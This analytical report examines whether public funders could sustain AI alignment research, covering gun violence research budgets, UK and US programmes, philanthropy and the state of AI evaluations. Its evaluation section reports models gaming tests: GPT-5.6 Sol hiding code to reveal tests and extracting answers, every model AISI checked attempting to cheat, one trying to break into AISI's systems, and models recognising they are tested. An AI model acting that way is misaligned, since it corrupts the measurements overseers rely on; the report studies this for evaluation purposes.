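That December Congress agreed to spend $25 million a year, split between CDC and NIH. Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again* (2020) notes that Democrats had asked for twice as much. The collaborative's findings can't have persuaded Congress, because the House had voted for CDC funding in June, before the collaborative made its first grants. The collaborative may still have helped, for instance by giving researchers projects to build on when they applied for federal grants.

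The Trace (2025), a news outlet that covers gun violence, found that federal agencies had spent more than $137 million on gun violence research since 2020, compared with nearly $25 million in the five years before that and about $500,000 a year in the previous decade. The money drew a more varied group of scholars into the field, and they worked on regions and questions that earlier research had neglected.

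After the administration changed in 2025, CDC's Division of Violence Prevention lost about three-quarters of its staff, according to the University of Michigan's *CDC data is helping combat gun violence*. That March, NIH cancelled a five-year study of firearm violence prevention in Asian American households after 18 months because it no longer served the agency's priorities, Truthout reports. The president's proposed CDC budget included no money for gun violence.

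Congress didn't agree to this. A House committee voted to remove the research money for 2026, but GIFFORDS's *Senate Appropriators protect critical funding for gun violence prevention research* (2025) reports that the Senate's committee kept it with votes from both parties, and the $25 million survived. The House committee voted to remove it again in June 2026, according to GIFFORDS's *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026).

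So the field's supporters won an appropriation and defended it under a hostile president, but they couldn't make the administration spend it as before. The director of New Jersey's gun violence research centre told The Trace (2026) that new federal funding opportunities had largely disappeared by January 2026. The centre had received far more applications than usual and raised its yearly awards from around $700,000 to $1.1 million. The extra money is useful, but the total is tiny beside the federal $25 million. State money isn't secure either, as the governor had proposed cutting the centre's budget by a third in 2025.

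Researchers in less controversial fields had the same problem. By ProPublica's count, NIH ended more than 1,450 grants in 2025, after ending fewer than five for breaches of its terms from 2012 until then. Congress restored much of the science budget in early 2026, but Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reports advocates' complaints that the money was reaching scientists too slowly. It also reports that Sean Eddy, a Harvard biologist whose software geneticists use worldwide, lost his grant in 2025 and has had to let almost all of his staff go. Outside use of a field's results is good evidence that the field passes the results test, but it didn't protect his grant.

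### Do defenders distort the research?

The strongest argument against relying on a constituency is that it will push research towards what its members want. Best's work supports this. As AIDS research grew, advocates for other diseases complained that they received fewer "dollars per death", and Congress pressed NIH to bring spending closer to mortality. Money also shifted away from diseases that mainly affect women or racial minorities, except breast cancer. Lung and liver cancer gained less than their death rates would predict, probably because people blame the patients for smoking or drinking. Best also notes in the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded* that people with pancreatic cancer often die too soon to campaign.

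Pancreatic cancer later got its own campaign and a bill that would have directed $888 million to it over five years. In Hughes's account (2013, *Advocacy's Power and the Disease Olympics*), scientists objected that Congress was overriding NIH's judgement, and pointed out that the disease was unusually hard to study because symptoms appear late. Harold Varmus, the director of the National Cancer Institute, warned that every other group would want a bill of its own. The sponsors dropped the earmarked sums and widened the bill to other hard-to-treat cancers, and it became law.

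There are good replies to the objection. Hegde and Sampat found that lobbying was more likely to accompany changes in funding where the scientific opportunities were better, so some of it may give officials useful information. The grants that responded to earmarks also made up less than a third of NIH's total. Best's own dissertation, *Illnesses as Interests*, found that gains for one disease tended to spill over to others, because the campaigns enlarged the whole budget.

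These replies are more convincing about total funding than about how it is divided among fields. Campaigns may well have brought more money to medical research overall while leaving sickle cell disease with a smaller share than it deserved. The spillovers also occurred in years when the budget was growing. When it is flat, a gain for one field is more likely to come at another's expense.

Researchers can reduce the risk by asking their field's supporters to defend a budget and a broad topic, and leaving the choice of projects to reviewers or programme managers. This won't satisfy every opponent. When the gun research money passed in 2019, Representative Thomas Massie predicted in TheBlaze's *Congress spending deal includes millions for the feds to research gun violence* that it would pay for biased, anti-gun studies. The collaborative's consultations with the NRA were a sensible precaution,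 but the House committee's votes suggest they won over few Republicans.

### Which defenders last?

**Grant recipients** have the clearest reason to defend a budget, and legislators know it. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* estimated that, for each dollar spent lobbying for earmarked funds, American universities got back $11 to $17 if they had a member on the Senate's appropriations committee, $20 to $36 if they had one on the House committee, and about nothing if they had neither. Support that depends on one member's seat can end at an election, and a young field has few recipients.

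**Industry** has more money and can stay interested for decades, but it wants things in return. In 2016, more than 1,400 lobbyists worked on a bill in Congress that would temporarily increase NIH funding and permanently loosen the approval of new drugs. The Intercept's *New Report Exposes Patient Advocacy Groups as a Big Pharma Scam* (2016) reports that patient groups had sent 43% of the public comments on the House version. It also cites a study in which at least 15 such groups had drug or biotechnology company representatives on their boards. Such a group may defend a budget well, but a foundation shouldn't count it as independent of the industry. Industry can also oppose funding for research that might lead to rules it dislikes.

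**The agency** that funds a field is essential to defending its budget, but it is easily overpowered. Its staff know the field and run its grants. However, their superiors can dismiss them, as happened at CDC, or scare them off a subject, as happened there after 1996.

**Voters** look like the most durable defenders of a field's budget on this evidence, especially when organised groups speak for them and both parties have reason to listen. According to Texas Public Radio, constituents urged the handful of Republicans who helped restore science funding in 2026 to do so. *The Birth of the Congressional Clinic* (Godefroy, 2018) found signs of a similar effect without looking at lobbying. When the years of life lost to a disease rose by 1% in the districts of members of the relevant House subcommittee, NIH's spending on that disease rose by about 0.8% to 1.1%. The study covers 1985 to 2002 and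 measures illness in a district, not what voters asked for.

Gun violence research has voters and well-organised groups on its side too, but its support in Congress comes mainly from one party, so its budget is at risk whenever that party loses power. AI safety spending would be much more secure with support from both parties.

### The constituency test in observable terms

A foundation can check most of this from public documents and a few interviews. It would ask four questions:

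1. Which office is responsible for the field? The office should have a formal mandate, a named head, staff, and a call for proposals within the past year.
2. Does the budget state an amount for the field? The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for 2027 treats any item with a dollar figure in the law or its committee reports as a separate activity.
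3. Did the money reach researchers? For 2026, Congress required the agencies in that bill to report each month on the funds they had committed, so an outsider could compare this with the appropriation.
4. Who objected the last time someone proposed a cut? The foundation should count only organisations that take no money from it, and check whether legislators from more than one party supported them.

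The first three questions are about the public body, and the fourth is about the budget's outside defenders. If nobody has proposed a cut yet, the foundation can ask whether any independent group has already written to legislators to support the budget. A promise to write later is much weaker evidence.

Funding is safer when the amount is written into the law itself than when it appears only in the accompanying report. In 2025 a former head of CDC's violence prevention division warned that a stopgap budget could let the administration redirect the gun research money, since it might cancel the report language that reserved the money. Shooting News Weekly's *Dems very concerned their gun violence research slush fund may dry up*, a source hostile to the research, reprints the warning.

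By these questions, gun violence research probably met the test fully in 2024. In late 2026 it meets the test only partly. It still has its defenders and its appropriation, but CDC has lost most of the staff who ran the work.

Nearly all of this evidence is American. In Britain, ministers set research budgets for several years at a time and Parliament seldom changes them. A field there would have to persuade ministers and Treasury officials, so a foundation should ask who defended the field in the last spending review and whether its budget has survived a change of government.

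## How much public money already reaches alignment research?

Several governments now fund some alignment research, but philanthropists fund far more, and the gap has widened in 2026. Britain has the most substantial public programmes. Much of its spending on AI safety and security goes to testing models and defending computer systems, which a government would want to do even if nobody were working on alignment, so that money has to be counted separately.

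### Britain's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the closest thing the field has to a public grant programme. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the science ministry (DSIT) in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

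Some of this money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller private funders also support the fund. Coefficient Giving isn't on the list. The public partners include UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, Britain's main research funder), ARIA, and government bodies in Canada and Australia. Public funders are sharing the funding with private ones, not taking it over from them. Unusually, some of the funders build the systems that the grantees study.

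AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them all for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped these applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The method therefore falls somewhere between peer review and selection by a programme manager. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average was probably about £450,000.

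The application figures don't show whether the field could use much more public money. About 7.5% of applicants succeeded, a lower rate than NIH's 10% in 2025, but AISI shortlisted about 1.7 proposals for each award, and the workforce test requires at least two fundable ones. AISI may have shortlisted only as many as it could review in depth, so this doesn't show a shortage of fundable proposals. Anyone planning a larger programme would want to know how many of the other 700 were good enough to fund.

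Some grantees are established scientists from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Myers's work on NIH suggests that it takes several million dollars to make a scientist change direction. These projects are cheap to start because they extend the researchers' existing work (Silverstein helped develop the training method), but for the same reason some of the researchers may leave alignment research when the grant ends.

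DSIT expected a second round to open in the summer of 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason for the change. Researchers who had planned to apply that summer lost the only public call aimed specifically at their field, though AISI still expects to run other academic grant programmes.

AISI has run two other grant schemes. Its Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and pays in arrears as grantees report on their milestones, according to AISI's *Grants*. An earlier scheme supported 20 projects on how society can withstand AI-related failures. The Challenge Fund overlaps with alignment because its aims include human oversight and control of AI systems, but protecting critical industries and preventing misuse are just as prominent in the UK government's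 *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

### What the £120 million is for

AISI also does its own research. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, "to maintain current operations". That is a cut of 9%, and inflation would reduce the value of the funding further each year. Over the same period ARIA's whole budget was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million a year.

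On 24 October 2026 the government announced £120 million for AISI on top of the £240 million already planned for the four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give the period over which it will be spent. If AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

The Treasury describes the money as being for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards, and gives no figure for alignment. The rest of the package is more clearly about security:

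- £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in important computer systems
- £60 million for AI-based cyber defences

These three items and AISI's increase total £415 million. AISI gets about 29% of that, and an unknown part of AISI's share goes to alignment research. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, whose job is to investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue, though it might eventually produce useful evidence for alignment researchers.

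### ARIA changes course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million. It started with the aim of building AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In the original plan, some teams would develop the mathematics for describing the world and stating safety requirements, others would build software tools, and a single non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning.

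In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. It had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select none of the teams, the officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

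An agency run by programme managers is supposed to work this way, and the reasoning seems sound. A review panel would probably have finished the competition and awarded the money. But after a few conversations, close to the application deadline, £18 million that a non-profit could have won for safety research was no longer available.

The programme has since moved towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles while another team attacks the results. Nora Ammann, formerly the programme's technical specialist, has succeeded Dalrymple as director and set out a new thesis for it in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that some of the mathematical work continues. One of the closed projects was Vanessa Kosoy's on the learning theory of AI safety, which was closer to alignment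 theory than most of the others.

A lot of this could still help make AI systems safe. Dalrymple points out that software that carries a proof is much harder for an AI system to fake than software that only passes tests. But counting the whole £59 million as alignment research would be generous.

### The United States, Canada and the EU

The clearest American example is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme worth about $20 million that the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened in 2023 and funded jointly with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and its main funding partner, Good Ventures. The solicitation covered two rounds, in 2023 and early 2024. NSF ran the competition through its usual peer-review panels and announced nearly $11 million in first awards in autumn 2023. The programme funded research on how to make systems that learn from data safe with high confidence, a topic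 that is broader than alignment but includes a fair amount of it. The field's main donor could therefore put its own money through a public agency's panels and learn how they treated the field.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST, is AISI's nearest counterpart. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set it up. The government renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on national security and commercial standards. It tests models, often under voluntary agreements with AI companies, but does not give grants to alignment researchers.

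DARPA pays for work on whether military AI systems are reliable. Its AI Quantified programme funds research into mathematical guarantees of what a system can do, and another programme, SABER, trains teams to attack AI systems meant for the battlefield. An alignment researcher could compete for some of this money, provided a programme manager saw a military use for the work.

Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute in November 2024. Part of the institute's research goes through CIFAR, a research charity that receives public and private money. CIFAR also backs the Alignment Project and advertised its call for proposals to Canadian researchers.

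The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing risks from these models, including loss of human control. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, also funds projects on robust and trustworthy AI, some of which overlap with alignment.

| Body or programme | Money | Who chooses | Main purpose |
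|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27m for the first round, partly private | AISI staff, then expert reviewers and a board | Alignment research |
| AISI (UK) | £60m a year to 2029/30, plus £120m | Its own managers | Testing, with some alignment research |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA, UK) | £59m | Programme director | Mathematical assurance, now mostly for cybersecurity |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF, US) | About $20m from 2023, partly private | Peer-review panels | Safety of systems that learn |
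| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Up to $10m in 2024 | Its own managers | Testing and standards |
| AI Quantified and SABER (DARPA, US) | Not a single budget | Programme managers | Reliable and secure military AI |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | Its own managers and CIFAR | Research and testing |
| AI Office (EU) | About €9m in contracts, 2025 | Competitive tender | Help with assessing risks |

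Only the funding in the first row is mainly for alignment research. Governments have larger sums available for AI. UKRI, for instance, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, and its listed areas include explainable AI, which is close to interpretability. The Alignment Project's £27 million is equal to less than 2% of that sum.

### What philanthropists spend

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its total across all causes in 2025, including global health and farm animal welfare, was just over $1 billion, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

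Public funding is small by comparison. If we count the Alignment Project, the whole of Safeguarded AI and the NSF programme as alignment research, and treat all of their funding as public, the total is about $134 million at about $1.33 to the pound, which governments are spending over several years. That is less than 40% of what one foundation committed in 2025, and less than the $160 million the same foundation gave to a single organisation in 2026. The total excludes AISI's in-house alignment research, because AISI's budget doesn't show it separately.

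The comparison is rough, because Coefficient Giving's figures cover more than alignment research. One recent grant, for example, gave $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data and benchmarks on AI progress. Many of the grants also last several years, so commitments in 2026 will exceed spending. But the difference is so large that a better count of either side would be unlikely to reverse it.

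Coefficient Giving's share of all philanthropy for AI safety is harder to pin down. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the total, without a percentage. It estimates that donors gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023, some $9 billion to $15 billion, as to AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which $168 million is between 22% and 37%. The true share was probably higher, since the $168 million may not include grants for AI policy. It has very likely risen since, because Coefficient Giving's commitments have increased about sixfold.

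The foundation says it wants other donors to join for several reasons. Many of its best grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can let Good Ventures give another. Other donors can also support groups that Good Ventures prefers not to fund, and can correct the foundation's mistakes. For example, the foundation says it was slow to see that technical safety work was becoming more valuable, and was glad another fund had been making grants in the meantime.

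All of these are arguments for more philanthropists. Coefficient Giving isn't preparing to leave, and it expects more private money to arrive. It says it is growing so quickly partly to prepare organisations for "a potential wave of new philanthropic funding". That funding could come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich if Anthropic sells shares to the public. Alignment research is moving away from a hand-off in the strict sense, because public funding would have to grow much faster than it has so far just to keep its present share.

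### From AISI to Resolution

In 2026 some of the people who ran the Alignment Project left government for Resolution, a new organisation with philanthropic funding that launched under the name Sequent. It brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the alignment team. Daniel Murfet and three colleagues came from Timaeus.

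Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder. It gave Resolution a base grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. It includes a small budget for funding other researchers, which may soon be allocated in part by a few people who used to help choose recipients of public grants.

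At the launch, the founders said they wanted a much stronger basis for confidence that a very capable AI system would be safe before anyone trains it, and that AI companies' largely experimental work was unlikely to provide this. According to Resolution, existing theory groups are small and separate. The founders worried that if these groups exchanged ideas only every six months, there would be too few exchanges before very capable AI arrived. They thought researchers from different areas could talk regularly in one large organisation. It could also pay for the engineering needed to automate parts of the research, and have good enough security for companies to grant access to their most advanced models. They also thought it would find it easier to raise money.

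They considered joining an AI company but decided against it. If they found that alignment was very hard, they wanted to be free to say so loudly, and they thought safety teams inside companies had settled on too few approaches.

In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving wrote that he was leaving AISI to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He called AISI his favourite job so far, said he would stay on as an adviser, and encouraged other senior researchers to apply for his post. He thought that what friction there was from working inside government had in many ways decreased during his time there. He also wrote that when he left Google DeepMind, he had underestimated how much useful safety research could happen outside AI companies.

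The move does show how the two kinds of funder compare in size. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, while AISI reports that it has recruited over 100 technical staff for all its work. At the same exchange rate, the £120 million that the Treasury added to AISI's budget about equals the single grant to Resolution.

Resolution also bears on the workforce test. It pays well above what universities and non-profits usually offer, though it doesn't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Its founders accept that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may be making the shortage worse. They don't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, which they acknowledge could leave fewer opportunities for early-career researchers. A public programme to train new researchers would compete with Resolution for supervisors.

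### Who argues for public spending?

Early in 2026 ministers presented alignment mainly as a way to make people trust AI enough to use it. When DSIT announced the Alignment Project's first grants in February, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption. By October the case for spending was mostly about national security. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports a speech that month in which Narayan said Britain had to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems.

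A series of incidents had made it easier to argue for public funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. It adds that news emerged in September that an OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government health statistics website during training. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Treasury announced the £120 million two days later.

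In October 2025 the government intended to hold AISI's budget flat for four years. A year later it increased the budget by half, with a separate unit for rogue agents. Incidents before the PHP shutdowns probably contributed to the increase, but we can't separate their effect from that of lobbying or of faster progress in AI generally. The shutdowns themselves can't be the main cause, because the government must have been planning its Budget before they happened.

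The technology industry did some of that lobbying. The trade body techUK asked for extra money for AISI in its Budget submission, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomes the increase. techUK calls AISI one of Britain's most credible contributions to international work on AI. Under the constituency test, techUK is a useful ally because it doesn't need Coefficient Giving's money. But its members sell technology and may be less supportive of research that leads to costly rules.

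AISI has already survived one change of government. The Conservatives founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, renaming it the AI Security Institute. Gun violence research in America never had this support from both main parties. AISI's funding is less certain. DSIT describes its spending plans as a guide, and says it may move money away from programmes that aren't delivering what it expected. It used that flexibility, or something like it, in AISI's favour in 2026, but a later government could use it to cut AISI's funding.

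Alignment research is more exposed to cuts than AISI as a whole. The Treasury, techUK and the security minister all defended the increase by pointing to testing, technical expertise or protection from attack. If AISI had to make cuts, it would probably protect the tests that ministers and other governments rely on, and few people outside the field would notice a smaller alignment budget.

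## Do evaluations meet the criteria?

Ministers justified AISI's larger budget mainly by pointing to its testing, so evaluations have a better chance of lasting public funding than the rest of alignment research. Public institutes already run evaluations, and European law requires some of them. But several evaluation methods are weak, and evaluators themselves produced the best evidence of this in 2026.

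### From a test score to a safety judgement

The simplest evaluation is a list of questions with known answers. A program marks the model's replies, and the score is the share that are correct. For open-ended questions, another AI model usually does the marking, using a written guide. In an agent evaluation, the model gets tools and a longer task, such as finding a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network.

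Other evaluations don't measure ability. Safeguard tests check whether an attacker can get past a model's refusals. Propensity tests estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its users. Uplift studies compare people who do a task with the model's help with people who have only, say, an internet search.

A score is still some distance from a safety judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and relies on donations, is known for its time horizons. Its researchers estimate how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled person, run the model on the tasks, and fit a curve that relates success to task length. In simplified form:

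P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours. The constant β controls how fast this chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. If h is 10 hours and β is 1, the model completes two-thirds of five-hour tasks and one-third of 20-hour tasks.

METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR had already judged that small improvements on an earlier OpenAI model were unlikely to let AI automate its own research or copy itself out of human control. The new horizon was on trend, and METR found no change in the model's design, training or access to tools that would alter the risk, so it kept its earlier conclusion. METR measured only the horizon and relied on expert judgement to decide what it meant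 for risk.

AI companies test their own models and sometimes invite outsiders such as METR to test them. Government institutes also test models, often before release. Universities wrote many of the public benchmarks. Non-profits that run evaluations rely mostly on philanthropic money.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. It cheated more often than any public model that METR had run with the same software. On one task it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and on another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

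| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the longest interval ends at nearly six years of full-time work. None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that takes a shortcut hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating, and discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

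METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but part of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was testing.

### Two benchmarks that failed their audits

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether a model can fix bugs in real software. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many tests rejected correct solutions, for instance because they required a function name that the problem never mentioned.

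That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement could have been noise. The researchers also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory, so the scores partly measured what the models had seen in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the best score on 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that researchers working with AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken.

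The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied answers from the projects' own records. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes one person's independent audit of the full set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's two estimates are higher, but they also count tasks whose tests were too lenient. Without those tasks, the estimates fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the audit's range.

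The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it had meanwhile reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4. Reproducibility is useful, but two groups can get the same score on a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Models that cheat or notice the test

Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. AISI looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability and found that every model it checked had tried it. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI regards these figures as lower bounds because the AI model it used to spot the attempts may have missed some. Cheating rates didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI suspects that training methods matter more.

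AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that the obvious checks for cheating don't work well. When researchers asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. As far as it knows, no successful cheating has slipped through, but this slows the work. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

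Some models also reason about whether they are being tested. METR saw a good deal of this in GPT-5.6 Sol. In an AISI experiment, an agent confined to a test environment worked out which organisation was running it and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research despite precautions against this.

This matters most for propensity tests, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. It thought that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether misbehaviour had become rarer or better hidden.

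### Are the methods converging?

Researchers have called for more rigour for several years. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, published *We need a Science of Evals* in 2024. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argued in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* that the field should learn from aviation and drug testing. They wanted measures that reflect performance in real use and are repeatedly refined, and institutions to maintain them.

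There is some progress on all three. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which has ten members including Britain, the United States and the EU, completed its first guide in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure, check that the test measures it, compare automatic marking with human marking on a sample, and record every change they make to a test.

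The guide covers only existing automated tests, mostly of ability. It leaves out agent, safeguard, propensity and uplift evaluations, and the interpretation of results. These omissions don't prove that evaluators disagree. For agents, the guide refers readers to detailed advice elsewhere, and the network's members ran a joint exercise on testing agents in 2025. But AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes agents as a priority for later guidance. AISI has also found that the amount of computing an evaluator allows an agent changes both the agent's measured ability and how fast AI seems to be improving. NAAIMES treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice.

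Evaluators clearly agree on the problems, which is one sign of settled methods. By late 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that the policies it first compared in 2024 all used capability thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The test also requires that evidence has settled a real dispute and the losing side has accepted it. The SWE-bench episode fits, since OpenAI retracted its own advice. But that agreement was about which benchmark to abandon, and METR's three horizons show that researchers don't yet agree on how to score a capable model's run. The settled-methods test is **partly met**, and automated capability tests come closest to meeting it.

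### Which results can an outsider check?

Evaluations produce the kind of yearly figures that officials like. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models' success rate on hour-long software tasks above 40%, up from under 5% in late 2023. In cybersecurity, models moved from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025.

However, these figures show the progress of AI systems, and they could rise without any progress in evaluation research. Better evidence would be that test results predict what models do outside the test, or that different evaluators reach similar estimates of the same model. An outsider could also check whether evaluators warned of a kind of incident before it happened. Institutes could make a good start by publishing such predictions each year and scoring them the next.

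Government use of the findings is some evidence of their value. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says they inform policy and AISI's dealings with AI companies and security agencies. This is the government's own account, and it doesn't identify any decision that changed because of a result.

Public test questions end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, so NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private. Canada's institute recommends as much openness as possible about methods, but would withhold data that could help someone build a weapon. Both policies are sensible, but they make the most important results the hardest for outsiders to check. The results test is **partly met**.

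### Are there enough evaluators?

Government hiring provides the clearest figures. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100. Some of them work on alignment or on ways to control AI systems, so the number of evaluators is smaller. The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year. At $250,000 a person, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

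An institute inside government needs fewer project leaders than a grant programme, and AISI has shown that one country can staff one in a few years. It would be much harder for every country in the network to do the same. If the other nine members each wanted 50 technical staff, they would need 450 people, equal to three-quarters of the technical AI safety workforce in the 2025 tally. Many would have to come from machine learning, software or security.

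Checking the tests also takes a lot of labour. In OpenAI's first audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, for a total of more than 800 reviews. In the second, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, for a total of about 1,400. Ordinary software engineers can do this after some training, so a public body could probably buy the work. It would be harder to find enough biologists or weapons specialists to check tests in their fields.

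Newcomers can train on public or company salaries, which meets the replacement half of the workforce test. AISI has also made much of its software and guidance public, so a new team need not start from nothing. But AISI's chief scientist left in 2026, the American centre has no permanent head, and few people have led a programme of this kind. The workforce test is therefore **partly met**.

### Who requires evaluations?

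The EU has created the steadiest demand for evaluations. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

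A code of practice gives companies a way to comply. As NAAIMES points out, it requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to reflect the ability in question and hold outside the test. Under the code, companies should also use qualified independent evaluators, but they are excused if they search early and can't find any. A shortage of evaluators could therefore reduce demand for them.

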